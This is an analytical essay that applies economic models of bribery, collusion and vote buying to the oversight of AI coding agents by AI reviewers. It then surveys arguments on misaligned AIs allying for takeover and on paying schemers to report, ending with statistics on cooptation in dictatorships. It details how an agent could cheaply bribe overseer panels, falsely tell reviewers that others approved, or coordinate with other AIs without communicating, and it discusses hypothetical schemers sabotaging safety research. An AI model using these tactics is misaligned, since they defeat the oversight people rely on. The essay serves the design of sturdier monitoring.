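Rewarding a reviewer for reporting flaws works only if the reviewer can hide a flaw but not invent one. A reviewer that can invent flaws will collect rewards for false reports, or demand payment from an innocent coding agent for not filing one. Requiring each report to include a failing test that anyone can rerun, rather than a general complaint about poor design, is good protection against this.

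The coding agent might also bribe the reviewer not to look at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this kind of deal to Tirole's model. Suppose one change in ten has a flaw, and a proper review uses computing time worth 2 to the reviewer. Scrutiny loses the coding agent an average of 10 per change, so it can offer the reviewer a bribe worth 6 not to look. At *w* = 60, looking earns the reviewer an expected 6, or 4 after subtracting the computing time, so it accepts the bribe. The company has to raise the reward to 80 to prevent the deal. If looking took no computing time, 60 would still be enough, which fits the paper's finding that the principal can ignore such deals when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost.

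### Collusion-proof rules and their limits

The collusion-proofness principle holds that, under certain conditions, the company gains nothing by choosing rules under which it expects bribery. If the coding agent would pay the reviewer 30 to hide a flaw under some set of rules, the company could instead fine the coding agent 30 for the flaw and pay the reviewer 30 directly. Both agents would end up where the bribe would have left them. A company looking for the best rules can therefore consider only those that leave no profitable bribe.

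*Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) works out which contracts withstand collusion when the conspirators don't fully know each other's circumstances. Their ignorance helps the principal, because a reviewer that doesn't know how much the coding agent stands to lose may ask for too large a bribe, and the deal may fail even when both could have gained from it. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) shows that a weaker form of the principle holds for agents whose private information is related. In that case, the best collusion-proof rules still achieve less than the principal could if the agents couldn't collude.

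The principle therefore doesn't imply that preventing bribery is cheap. It also assumes that the principal can reproduce any side deal in its own rules, which is difficult if reviewers differ and the company can't tell which of them take bribes. Suppose ten changes in a hundred contain accidental flaws that the coding agent wants to hide, and only one reviewer in ten would accept a bribe. If the company pays a reward of 60 for every reported flaw, it spends 600 to catch one flaw that it would otherwise have missed. If a missed flaw costs the company less than 600, it does better to pay no rewards and tolerate some bribery.

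These models usually assume, cautiously, that the conspirators can make a binding agreement. If the coding agent's promises are not credible, the company could pay less for honesty than the models imply. Tirole points out that observable collusion understates the effect of collusion on organisations, because they have already limited rewards and discretion to prevent it. The absence of bribes in a well-designed organisation is therefore weak evidence that its overseers are incorruptible.

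### Buying a majority for pennies

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that buying a majority can cost almost nothing, even though a panel seems harder to corrupt than a single reviewer because the briber has more members to pay. In its example, three neighbours jointly own a green space and would all hate to see it built over. A developer promises each of them a penny for a yes vote, plus full compensation if that vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome.

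The trick works in the same way on five AI overseers. Suppose three of them must approve a change, and each loses 10 if a bad change goes through. The coding agent promises each overseer something worth 0.01 for approving, and another 10 if its approval was pivotal. Each overseer then faces these results:

| Other overseers who approve | Result if it rejects | Result if it approves |
|---|---|---|
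| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | −10 | −9.99 |

Approving leaves an overseer 0.01 better off in every row. If exactly two others approve, its own approval lets the change through and it loses 10, but the coding agent repays that loss and adds 0.01. In the other rows its verdict doesn't affect the outcome, and it still gets 0.01 for approving. All five overseers therefore approve. No single approval is then pivotal, so the coding agent owes 0.05 in total, while the overseers together lose 50.

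Enlarging the panel doesn't prevent the trick, which works under any majority rule short of unanimity. Dal Bó also shows that the briber need not approach everyone. On a panel of five, four approvals already make each one unnecessary, so the coding agent can leave out one overseer that it expects to report the offer. If a second overseer is incorruptible, the remaining three must all approve. Each is then pivotal, and the price rises sharply to 30.

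Talking among themselves doesn't protect the overseers either, because if all five agree to reject, each can still gain 0.01 by breaking the agreement. They would need a way to punish members who break it, which Dal Bó sees as one use of political parties. Copies of one AI model might avoid the problem without punishment. The table treats the other verdicts as fixed, but a copy that expects the others to reason exactly as it does might compare only two outcomes, all five rejecting and all five approving. It would then reject, because a loss of 9.99 is worse than no loss. Experiments would be needed to find out whether current models reason this way when they meet such an offer.

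The overseers must also believe the coding agent's promise. If exactly three of them approve, the agent owes 30.03, and in Dal Bó's model it always pays, perhaps to protect its reputation with later committees. But when the scheme works, the agent never has to pay that sum, so the overseers have no record of past payments to judge it by. An automatic payment program that the overseers can inspect would solve this too, but only if the program could read their verdicts.

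### Hiding verdicts and holding overseers to them

The bribe is cheap only if the briber can reward decisive votes differently from others. If the coding agent sees only whether the change went through, it can't tell whose approval was decisive. It then has to promise three overseers 10 each for a favourable outcome, which raises the price from almost nothing to 30. The price is also 30 if the coding agent can see individual verdicts but can pay each overseer only for its own. Hiding names alone may not prevent cheap bribery. Dal Bó notes that a briber who sees the vote count can design more complicated offers that cost almost nothing, although these are less reliable and require the voters to know about one another's offers.

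Even the price of 30 applies only if the overseers don't think the matter is already settled. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the panel. In the paper's simple example, bribing all the members lowers the bribe each one requires, because every extra bribe makes the other votes less likely to change the outcome. A coding agent could have a similar effect by falsely telling each reviewer that the others have approved, so the company should give reviewers a reliable way to check such claims or train reviewers to disregard them.

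The case in which Dal Bó's briber pays almost nothing also assumes that overseers care only about the outcome and not about their own verdicts. Suppose the company holds each overseer responsible for approving a bad change, so that an overseer who approves loses 4 whatever the others do. The coding agent must now compensate four of them for that loss, enough to keep any single approval from being pivotal, and the total bribe rises from almost nothing to 16. Dal Bó advises the principal to keep votes secret "unless the pressure stemming from individual accountability is strong and well advised". Constituents can hold a legislator responsible only for a vote they can see, and the briber can usually see it too.

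An AI developer can record every verdict for its own use and show the coding agent only the outcome. With the same numbers, the coding agent would then have to offer three overseers 14 each, or 42 in all. Even then the bribes might fail, because each overseer still does better by rejecting if it expects the others to reject. This protection fails if an overseer can prove to the coding agent how it voted, for example by forwarding a signed log entry.

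The principal's reaction can also reveal a monitor's verdict. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, study an agent who threatens to retaliate against anyone who reports him. If the principal intervenes only when a monitor reports, every intervention identifies the likely informer, so monitors stay silent. They find that to succeed, the principal must make interventions a less reliable sign that someone reported. This should also interfere with payments for silence. If the company also stops some changes at random, the coding agent can't conclude from a blocked change that its reviewer broke the deal.

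### When one alarm is enough

If any one of the five overseers can stop an action, the coding agent needs all five approvals, so every overseer is pivotal. The agent must pay each of them 10, for a total of 50. Hiding the verdicts makes no difference here, since an approved change shows that all five approved.

The cost of this rule is false alarms. If each overseer wrongly objects to 2% of clean changes, and they make their mistakes independently, at least one objects in

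1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 9.6%

of clean cases. Requiring two or three alarms to stop a change reduces the false stops greatly, but lowers the price of corruption.

| Approvals needed | Price if the briber can reward pivotal verdicts | Price if it can pay only for the outcome | Clean changes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | about 0 | 30 | 0.008% |
| 4 of 5 | about 0 | 40 | 0.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 50 | 50 | 9.6% |

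If the company can hide the verdicts, requiring four approvals gives it most of the protection of unanimity with about one twenty-fifth as many false stops. If it can't, four approvals are hardly better than three, unless the company is sure that one overseer is incorruptible. In that case, that overseer's objection would make the other four pivotal, at a price of 40.

False alarms also use up human attention. Suppose ten changes in a thousand are bad and the overseers catch all of them. Under the single-alarm rule, people would have to review 105 stopped changes, 95 of them harmless. If a tired reviewer approves these changes without checking them, the company loses the protection it accepted the false alarms to get.

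Dal Bó considers a compromise in which the panel decides by majority but, after hearing the offers, can vote secretly to require unanimity for that decision. If any one of the five members can force the change, the price of bribing the panel is the full 50. The price falls to 30 if three must agree and to 10 if all five must. A company could let any AI overseer that receives an offer switch the case to unanimity, and decide all other cases by majority. Dal Bó warns that this right amounts to a veto when members' views differ, because a member can demand unanimity and then vote against a proposal it dislikes. The company would therefore need to check that an offer had really been made.

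A price of 50 deters the coding agent only if the change is worth less than 50 to it. When one alarm is enough, the company can raise that price cheaply by rewarding reports. Suppose it pays 20 for the first valid alarm. Any overseer could collect the reward if the other four stay silent, so the coding agent has to offer each of the five 30, which covers the loss of 10 and the missed reward of 20. This raises the total bribe from 50 to 150, and the company pays at most 20.

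All these prices apply only if the overseers notice the flaw. Five independent overseers that each miss 20% of flaws would all miss the same one only about three times in ten thousand. If they share the same blind spots, they all miss the same 20%, and the coding agent gets those flaws through without paying anybody. Kohli's nine judges had only two effective votes, which suggests that real panels are far from independent. If the overseers also all objected to the same clean changes, the false-alarm rate would fall from 9.6% towards 2%, so a company that measures few false alarms may have a panel with shared blind spots rather than an accurate one.

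### Keeping the briber unsure

In the models so far, the briber knows what each overseer stands to gain or lose. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang 2017) examines whether the principal can deter violations more cheaply by hiding this from the briber. The monitor earns a wage and loses it if the principal catches a false report. The briber is an agent who, before breaking a rule, weighs the gain against the bribe he will have to pay or the penalty he will suffer.

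Suppose a coding agent gains 40 from a violation and loses 100 if the reviewer reports it. The company detects 25% of false approvals and then withdraws the reviewer's budget, which is worth 160. The reviewer therefore loses 40 on average by lying, so the coding agent must offer a bribe of 40, which cancels its gain from the violation. An average loss of 40 is enough, even though the coding agent's penalty is 100, because the company only has to make the violation unprofitable. A coding agent that has already broken the rule would still offer up to 100 to avoid a report.

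Suppose the company gives 40% of reviewers the budget of 160 and the rest nothing, and only the reviewer itself knows which it received. An offer of 40 wins over every reviewer but uses up the whole gain. A tiny offer wins over the 60% with nothing to lose, but the others report it, so the expected penalty is 0.4 × 100 = 40. Either way, the violation brings no net gain. The company's average budget per reviewer falls from 160 to 64. In Ortner and Chassang's model, the best possible mix of budgets lowers it to about 37, and the saving is above 50% whenever the penalty is at least twice the gain.

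Unequal budgets would leave most reviewers unable to do their work, but the company could instead give every reviewer the same budget of 160 and vary how much it checks them. If the company rechecks a quarter of the verdicts from 40% of reviewers and none from the rest, the incentives are the same as before, but it rechecks 10% of all verdicts instead of 25%. Ortner and Chassang compare such schemes to a New York operation in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who offered them bribes.

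The reviewers must know which group they belong to. If they don't, each expects to lose 0.4 × 40 = 16 by lying, and an offer slightly above 16 is enough to bribe them all. They must also be unable to prove their group to the coding agent. A reviewer's claim to be under close scrutiny proves little, because unscrutinised reviewers have reason to claim the same to get a larger bribe. But if the coding agent can read the reviewers' configuration files, it can see which ones are safe to bribe, which eliminates the saving.

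Hidden incentives can also backfire when reviewers already differ in ways the coding agent can't see, such as how reluctant their training has made them to approve bad work. Varying the scrutiny makes some reviewers easier to bribe and others harder. Equal scrutiny works better if strong reluctance is more common than weak reluctance, because varying it would lead more lightly checked reviewers to accept a given bribe than it would lead closely checked ones to refuse it. If weak reluctance is more common, varied scrutiny works better.

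The company probably won't know which case it is in, and it can't find out from the total number of reports, which may fall because the coding agent breaks fewer rules or because it bribes more reviewers. Ortner and Chassang show that the company can learn more by comparing report rates among reviewers with different incentives at the same time. Closely checked reviewers refuse bribes at least as often as the others in any case, so their higher report rate alone is not informative. The company has to work out whether total reports would rise if it spread the same amount of scrutiny differently and the coding agent behaved as before. Suppose it rechecks 10% of some reviewers' verdicts, 20% of others' and 30% of the rest. If the average of the report rates in the 10% and 30% groups is higher than the rate in the 20% group, moving a few reviewers from the 20% group to the other two, in equal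 numbers, should reduce violations. If the average is lower, the company should do the reverse. After each shift, it has to wait for the coding agent to adjust its behaviour before it can usefully compare report rates again.

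## Arguments on whether rival AIs would side with each other or with people

In the bribery models, the principal stays in charge, so the most a briber can offer an overseer is a favour. Writers on more advanced AI consider a much larger bribe, a share of what AIs would control if people could no longer shut them down. They disagree about whether AIs with different goals would accept the offer or report it. Nobody has data on such systems yet, so the debate is about what an alliance among AIs would need and what people could offer instead.

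### The case for setting AIs against each other

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), the engineer Eric Drexler restates an argument from his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He wants to use very capable but untrusted AIs, even to answer questions about AI safety. Because any one of them might answer deceptively, he would have others check its answer for errors. The plan fails if they all agree to hide the errors. Drexler lists six conditions that make such an agreement difficult, each of which can fail, and argues that developers have ordinary practical reasons to create them.

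| Condition | How a developer could create it | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Many AIs | Have several propose answers and others criticise them | Using copies of one model for every role |
| Collusion fails unless everyone joins | Let any critic raise the alarm | People who ignore alarms |
| Different histories and goals | Vary the training and reward critics for exposing errors | A gain that all the AIs could share |
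| Limited communication | Connect AIs only where the task requires it | Messages hidden in ordinary text |
| One-off decisions | Use fixed models that keep no record of earlier questions | Long-term memory or a shared log |
| No common picture of the situation | Give each AI only the information it needs | AIs that work out the rest |

Suppose each of twenty AIs has a 10% chance of reporting a plot, independently of the others. There is an 88% chance that at least one will report it, compared with 41% for five AIs. But twenty copies that reason identically will all report or all stay silent, so the chance remains 10%. Adding AIs therefore does little to make a report more likely unless they reason differently, and current models tend to make the same mistakes.

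Drexler also proposes dividing the work. Some AIs propose competing plans, and people choose among them with advice from other AIs. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps while further AIs monitor budgets and deadlines. He points out that human organisations work in much the same way. But some of their inspectors take favours, so separating jobs isn't enough to keep overseers honest. His argument shows at most that some arrangements can prevent collusion. It doesn't reassure a developer whose agents share a workspace and remember past dealings.

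### The case for an alliance

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* starts from a similar situation but reaches the opposite conclusion. It considers artificial general intelligences (AGIs) whose goals conflict with each other's as well as with people's, and predicts that they would rather divide the spoils among themselves than work under human control.

AIs with different goals can still both gain by cooperating. Suppose one AI wants to cover the world with steel bridges and another with glass towers. If people shut both down, neither gets anything, so both would prefer a coin toss that gives the winner the whole world. They would lack a common interest only if each counted the other's success as its own loss. Even in a zero-sum debate, a threat to shut down both debaters would give them a reason to cooperate.

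AIs might not need to communicate to join a plot together. The author reasons that for any goal and situation some action works best, so as AIs get better at choosing actions, they also become more alike in how they choose. Each could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning. An AI that concludes it would join a plot and divide the gains fairly can infer that the others have concluded the same. The author compares this to two criminals who know each other well enough to invent the same alibi in separate interrogations. People would be left out because they reason differently and can't predict the AIs.

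This argument is weaker when the AIs differ in capability. Like people, a small reviewing model can't work out what a much larger model will do, so it would have to trust the larger model, which could predict the reviewer far better.

The allies would also need a way to divide the gains. The author suggests that AIs able to specify their own goals exactly could build a joint successor, an AI that pursues a weighted mixture of those goals, and hand it all their resources after each had inspected it. But they could build it only after removing people from control, and any of them might then sabotage it in its own favour. The author acknowledges this danger but expects AIs to manage at least as well as states that negotiate treaties, perhaps with the help of cryptography. Even an honest successor might do little for a weak AI, because the weak AI's goals could get a weight close to zero if the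 weights reflect what each AI could win in a fight.

A more general explanation is that powerful parties negotiate with each other faster than with anyone else, which gives them more chances to protect their interests. In a fictional example, a tribe offers to help one of two rival colonial powers trap the other. The two powers meet each other much more often than they meet the tribe, and the scheme leaks out in their other negotiations. The intended victim then makes its rival a better offer, and the two powers cheat the tribe together.

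One reader replied that real colonial powers fought each other constantly, with local peoples on different sides, and that the choice of ally seems to have mattered. The Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Pequot. The author asked how often the colonised ended up better off, and the reader claimed only that outcomes varied greatly. These examples give little support to a rule that strong powers unite, but they don't suggest that weaker groups can safely play them off against each other.

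If negotiating speed determines who shares the gains, weak AIs will be left out along with people. A small reviewer that checks one change and then stops can't take part in long negotiations between large agents. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect an alliance among AIs of similar strength than one that includes small overseers.

Another reader doubted that AIs would be in a position to plot, because much software answers a request and then forgets it. Such an AI might plan a hospital patient's next five minutes of care and then check a building's structure, without remembering the first task or knowing who sent either. It would meet Drexler's condition of one-off decisions, but a coding agent that works for days on one project would not. The reader who raised the colonial wars also questioned the assumption that every AI would be indifferent to people. AIs that partly share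 human goals could form a coalition with people, and even one such AI in the right place could expose a plot without being paid.

### Why a weak AI might report the plot

AIs plotting a takeover have to promise a weak AI overseer something in return for its silence, because it can report them. Once people lose control, the overseer has nobody to report to and cannot punish a broken promise, so the promise is not credible. The weakest AIs therefore have the most reason to expect their allies to cheat them after a takeover.

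Let *t* be the chance that a takeover succeeds if the overseer stays silent, *s* the share that the dominant agent promises it, and *k* the chance that the dominant agent pays. People promise a reward *w* for a report, and *h* is the chance that they pay. If the overseer gets nothing in all other cases, it does better to report when

*h* · *w* > *t* · *k* · *s*.

Suppose control of the world is worth 100, a takeover succeeds half the time and the dominant agent promises the overseer 20. If the dominant agent would keep its promise only one time in four, staying silent is worth 2.5 to the overseer. People who keep their promises half the time can beat that by promising a reward above 5. Even if the dominant agent promised the whole 100, silence would be worth 12.5, and people could beat it by promising more than 25. But if a joint successor guaranteed that the promise would be kept, the dominant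 agent could raise the value of silence to almost 50, and people would have to promise nearly 100.

People have an advantage when any one of several overseers can stop the plot. With ten overseers, the dominant agent must divide the 100 among them, so it can promise no more than 10 each on average. Even if it is certain to keep that promise, the offer is worth 5 to each overseer, and people can beat it by offering a little over 10 for the first report. An overseer that expects another to report has even less reason to stay silent, because *t* is then close to zero.

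This leaves out the risk that an overseer already involved in the plot exposes itself by reporting it. If the overseer values avoiding retraining or shutdown at 10, people who keep their promises half the time have to add 20 to the promised reward to offset that risk.

### What people could buy

*Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2025) proposes paying misaligned AIs to help people. A schemer is an AI that secretly pursues its own hidden goals, and an early schemer has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. In the paper's example, an AI company's model quietly sabotages safety research in 2028 but is too weak to attempt a takeover. Later that year, the company deploys a more capable misaligned model, which eventually takes over.

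The early model can't agree on terms with a successor that doesn't exist yet, so it can only hope to be rewarded for the sabotage. People can make it an offer now. Stastny and colleagues compare the early model to someone in a besieged city who thinks of betraying it in the hope that the conquering army will pay. Such traitors have had mixed success. People also need to win over only one or a few AIs, while a besieged city may have many potential traitors to pay. People lose some of their advantage if the dominant agent already works beside the overseer, because that agent can then make offers too.

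In return for payment, the model could demonstrate its misalignment, stop its sabotage, point out security holes or reveal the signals AIs use to collude when one monitors another. The company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests, and the model could decide how to spend it, provided the use was harmless. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had tools good enough to check whether the model had kept the deal.

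The price of an AI's cooperation depends on what the AI wants. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research institute Forethought, argues for training AIs to prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If an AI values an amount of money at its square root, a 10% chance of $100 is worth the same to it as a certain $1, whereas an AI indifferent to risk would demand $10. Such training would make it cheaper to pay an AI not to join a rebellion, but it could also make an AI reviewer easier to bribe, because a small immediate payment might appeal to it more than a large reward that depends on the outcome of an investigation.

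### Whether an AI could believe the offer

An AI might also think an offer of payment is a trick, because developers control much of what it sees and remembers and often test it in invented situations. Lukas Finnveden, in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, suggests that companies stop using fake deals as tests. They could also choose a string of characters, the "honesty string", and promise never to lie to an AI when it appears. The company would teach its models to recognise the string and remove it from ordinary users' messages. Finnveden also suggests that companies compensate AIs that suffer harm by helping people, especially if someone had deceived them.

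Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns these suggestions into rules for an imaginary company. Only designated administrators may use the honesty markers, the company logs every authorised use, and a compliance officer reports each quarter. The rules include exceptions that allow false statements between the markers in pretraining data and in adversarial tests of models that have learned to expect them.

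A model learns about the honesty markers through training, which the company controls, so a dishonest company could fake the whole policy. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests that an AI could look for evidence that would cost more to fake than the deal would cost to honour. An AI that does AI research might also know how well developers can implant false beliefs, and could use that knowledge to judge an offer. However, the paper concludes that current AIs have no source of information that their developers couldn't tamper with.

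Researchers have a mixed record of keeping promises to AI models. In one experiment that Finnveden describes, Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal if it would reveal disagreement it had been hiding in training. He kept the main promises, although the prompt also contained false statements about Anthropic's training. In an earlier experiment on models with hidden behaviour, researchers put a model in a similar bargaining situation and did not follow through when it confessed.

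### Contract and property rights

The law could make people's promises more credible. Stastny and colleagues cite Salib and Goldstein, among others, who discuss giving AIs property rights to reduce their incentive to use violence. If AIs could also make contracts, an AI's representative could sue a company that refused to pay for a valid report. Courts would provide the independent enforcement that dictators and their allies lack. If that raised the chance of payment from 50% to 90%, the reward needed to beat an offer worth 10 would fall from 20 to about 11.

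Contract rights would probably help people more than they would help a dominant agent, because courts don't normally enforce bribes. Property rights are less one-sided, because they would let an overseer keep its reward but also let a dominant agent pay larger bribes.

AIs currently have no legal personhood, so a company that put money in an account for an AI could later take it back. *A taxonomy of barriers* argues that new legal rights probably wouldn't entirely solve this. People tend to defend other people's property partly because their own could be taken next, but they may not feel threatened when someone takes an AI's money. The paper therefore favours payments that the AI can use immediately and nobody can reverse. Stastny and colleagues propose a foundation that would work around the lack of legal personhood, but they expect it could be difficult to bind its trustees to serve an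 AI.

### Whether people can offer enough

The people who want to make a deal may lack the authority to offer what the AI wants. An outside research group can't promise a model anything about how its developer will train it, and a developer can't commit future governments to share resources. A government might also forbid a company from negotiating with an AI known to be misaligned. Even people with the necessary authority might refuse to give the AI what it wants if they found its goals abhorrent.

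Finnveden accepts that compensation is limited. If an AI gave up an 80% chance of taking over the world, no company could give it anything close to 80% of all future resources in return. *A taxonomy of barriers* adds that deals may be useful only for a short time. At first, a company's controls may work so well that it has nothing to gain from a deal. After a sudden jump in capability, even $100 billion might not be enough. These limits matter less for weak overseers, whose prospects in a takeover are poor anyway, but people might still have to offer them more than a stronger AI does.

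*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against making such deals at all. In its example, people let a young AI become superintelligent in exchange for a share of the universe. The AI probably wouldn't value keeping promises for its own sake, so it would have no reason to deliver once it no longer needed them. This is a good argument against any deal in which people act first and then depend on the AI's goodwill. It is much weaker against paying for a report, because a company can check a security hole before it pays. The argument also applies to a dominant agent's promises to weaker AIs, which gives them another reason to report the plot.

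### What developers have promised so far

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from now on, for at least as long as the company exists. It has also committed to interviewing models about their own retirement. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Preserved weights would allow a company to compensate a model years later, as Finnveden and Forethought propose, but preservation is not a reward for reporting another AI.

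A model might also consider how developers have treated their other commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for largely giving up hard limits on releasing models in its 2026 safety policy, which relies instead on the company's own judgement that the benefits of a release exceed the risks. He also says the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. The policy concerned safety rather than payments to AIs, but it still gives a model some reason to doubt an expensive promise that falls due years later. Smaller deals would be easier to believe, and Stastny and colleagues recommend that developers start building a record by paying AIs immediately for improvements that people can check on the spot.

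## Statistics on cooptation and the survival of regimes

Researchers can use records on several hundred dictators since the Second World War to check whether rulers who give benefits in return for support keep power longer. On average they do, at least when researchers measure cooptation by whether the regime has a party or a legislature. It is much harder to show that cooptation is the reason. Some arrangements associated with fewer coups are also associated with more torture or more civil war.

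### Measuring cooptation and survival

Most bribes leave no public record, so researchers count what rulers hand out openly. Cabinet posts are an obvious measure because, as Meng and colleagues point out, ministers often get houses, luxury cars and control over government contracts on top of a good salary. Some studies use spending, such as the military budget per soldier. The most common measures are political parties and legislatures. Gandhi and Przeworski argue in *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats* (2007) that a ruler can pay people with his own money but needs a forum to negotiate policy concessions. King Hussein of Jordan, for example, gave the Muslim Brotherhood influence over education and social policy in exchange for its cooperation.

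Counting institutions doesn't measure what their members receive. Meng and colleagues found that 78% of authoritarian regimes had a legislature during the Cold War and 92% have had one since. When nearly every ruler has a legislature, having one can't explain why some rulers fall. These counts also treat an assembly that can block the ruler the same as one that only distributes favours, though only the first shares power. Gandhi and Przeworski mention that autocrats get more than 96% of their bills passed, which could mean that the members are well coopted or that they never had any influence.

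Informal deals are harder still to count. Gerschewski's chapter *Co-optation* (2023), in his book *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, distinguishes bringing new members into the elite from binding existing members more closely through shared interests and a sense of reciprocity. A list of party officials would include a businessman who joins the central committee, but not one who goes into business with the president's son. The book covers 45 periods of autocratic rule in East Asia since the Second World War. Gerschewski argues that cooptation has to fit with repression and legitimation, and that regimes combine the three either by mobilising people against an enemy or by keeping them passive with good economic results. If he is right, an average over all regimes may hide differences in what cooptation does in each kind.

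Researchers also have to choose what counts as survival. A coup can replace the ruler and leave the regime in place, so a practice that protects the regime may do little to protect the ruler. Studies of coups leave out rulers who fall to a revolution or lose a civil war.

### Reading a hazard estimate

A hazard is the risk that a ruler who is still in power loses it within the next year. Gandhi and Przeworski estimated this risk using 3,518 country-years of authoritarian rule in 139 countries between 1946 and 1996. They recorded whether each regime had no parties, a single party or several independent parties in the legislature. They then estimated how many parties each ruler needed to contain the opposition, based on the parties he had inherited, the number of leaders the regime had already had, and the share of other countries that were democracies.

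Among 354 rulers who left office alive, those with at least as many parties as the estimate lasted 8.38 years on average, and those with fewer lasted 3.30. If a ruler's risk is the same every year, it equals one divided by the average tenure. That gives 11.9% a year for rulers with enough parties and 30.3% for the others, a hazard ratio of

11.9 / 30.3 ≈ 0.39.

Statistical tables usually give the natural logarithm of this ratio, here −0.93, as the coefficient. A negative coefficient means a lower risk and zero means no difference. A constant risk is a reasonable assumption here because it implies that the standard deviation of tenures equals their average, and the reported standard deviations are 8.77 and 3.19 years.

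The averages leave out 116 rulers who were still in power when the data ended or who had died in office of unnatural causes. Survival models can include these rulers by counting the years they served without counting an exit. Adding those years lowers the two risks to about 8% and 19% but barely changes their ratio, which becomes 0.41. The difference in tenure is 5.08 years, with a standard error of 0.64, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the rulers with too few parties may also have been weaker in other ways, which the standard error doesn't account for.

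### Parties and tenure

One source of unfairness lies in the comparison itself. A ruler whose estimated need was zero can't have too few parties, so all 122 such rulers fall into the better group, and they probably faced less danger to begin with. It is safer to compare rulers with the same estimated need. The figures are average years in power:

| Estimated need | No parties | One party | Several parties |
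|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.34 | 10.05 | 10.06 |
| One party | 3.61 | 9.13 | 8.79 |
| Several parties | 1.86 | too few cases | 5.28 |

The gap remains in each row. Rulers who needed one party and had none lasted about five and a half years less than those who had one. Part of this gap could arise because a ruler who falls within two years has had little chance to found a party. But the arrangements changed during a ruler's tenure in fewer than 20% of cases, so this can't account for much of the gap.

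The top row doesn't fit the theory well, because these rulers supposedly had little opposition to buy off, yet those with parties lasted almost four years longer. Gandhi and Przeworski suggest that such rulers wanted cooperation in running the country or were being cautious. The same pattern would appear if parties had no effect on survival and only secure rulers dared to allow them.

Gandhi and Przeworski also report that single-party rulers last unusually long. Among rulers whose parties matched the estimate, those with one party lasted 2.79 years longer than those with none and 3.85 years longer than those with several. Gandhi and Przeworski call both differences statistically significant, but the standard errors, 2.11 and 2.01 years, are too large for that at the usual 5% level. They leave the reason for the differences open. Single parties reach into trade unions, youth groups and even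 stamp collectors' clubs, which could help a ruler adjust his concessions or simply watch people.

### Legislatures and coups

Coups set off 102 of the 201 autocratic breakdowns between 1950 and 2004, according to *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies* (Bove and Rivera, 2015). In the 114 autocracies Bove and Rivera studied over the same years, coups removed 134 leaders. They modelled the yearly probability of a coup from the presence of an elected legislature and the number of purges (the jailing or execution of political opponents). The model also included income, economic growth, past coups, protests and military spending.

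The risk of a coup was almost seven times as high without an elected legislature as with one. This ratio doesn't show how common coups were. If, for example, the yearly risk were 7% without a legislature and 1% with one, coups would remove about half the rulers without a legislature within ten years, and about a tenth of the others. The risk was also higher the more a ruler purged.

Bove and Rivera also tested how well the model distinguishes coup years from quiet years. They measured the chance that it gives a randomly chosen coup year a higher risk than a randomly chosen quiet year, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The full model scored 0.849. Removing legislatures lowered the score to 0.777, and removing purges as well lowered it to 0.754. Removing protests lowered the score by only 0.017, and removing military spending per soldier lowered it by 0.004. Data on legislatures therefore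 helps identify coup years far more than data on military spending per soldier does.

Part of the association may arise because officers who seize power often close the legislature. If the yearly data record whether a legislature existed in December, a March coup that closed the legislature will be counted as a coup in a country without one. Bove and Rivera therefore reran the model using the legislature's status one, two and three years earlier, and the association held. The sevenfold figure appears to come from the main model, which doesn't use these earlier values, so it may be too high even if the direction of the association is right.

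Their data include only coups that removed a leader, because failed plots are hard to document and governments sometimes invent them. A lower count could therefore mean that the elite was content or that its plots failed. The difference matters for cooptation, because a general who tries and fails has not been loyal. Rulers with an elected legislature can still be overthrown. In 18% of the coups, the regime had one and had carried out no purges, as in Thailand in 1957 and El Salvador in 1961.

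### Cabinet posts, spending and votes

Leonardo Arriola, in *Patronage and Political Stability in Africa* (2009), used the number of cabinet ministers to measure how widely African leaders spread patronage. He found that leaders who enlarged their cabinets stayed in power longer and ran a lower risk of a coup. Cabinet size is a more direct measure of buying individuals than the presence of a legislature. But it counts every post equally, even though a defence minister can do a president much more harm than a tourism minister can.

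A cabinet post is also worth less if its holder can lose it next month. *Dominant Party Rule, Elections and Cabinet Instability in African Autocracies* argues that how safely leaders can reshuffle ministers depends on whether they rule through a dominant party, the army or a personal following. Two cabinets of thirty ministers may therefore represent quite different bargains. The article cites Arriola's remark that scholars have blamed patronage for instability about as readily as they have credited it with stability.

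Whom a ruler pays can matter more than how much. African governments have often tried to keep power by buying off urban consumers. *Rethinking Coup Risk* argues that this makes coups more likely and that leaders do better to ally with established rural elites. It tests the argument on 44 sub-Saharan countries from 1960 to 2000 with a Cox model, which compares rulers at the same point in their tenure and so doesn't have to assume a constant risk. A simple count of benefits could therefore mislead, since the same spending could raise the risk of a coup in one regime and lower it in another.

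In Bove and Rivera's data, countries that spent more per soldier had fewer coups, but faster growth in the military budget made no clear difference. Spending per soldier is only a rough measure of what officers receive, because a high figure can also mean better equipment or a richer country.

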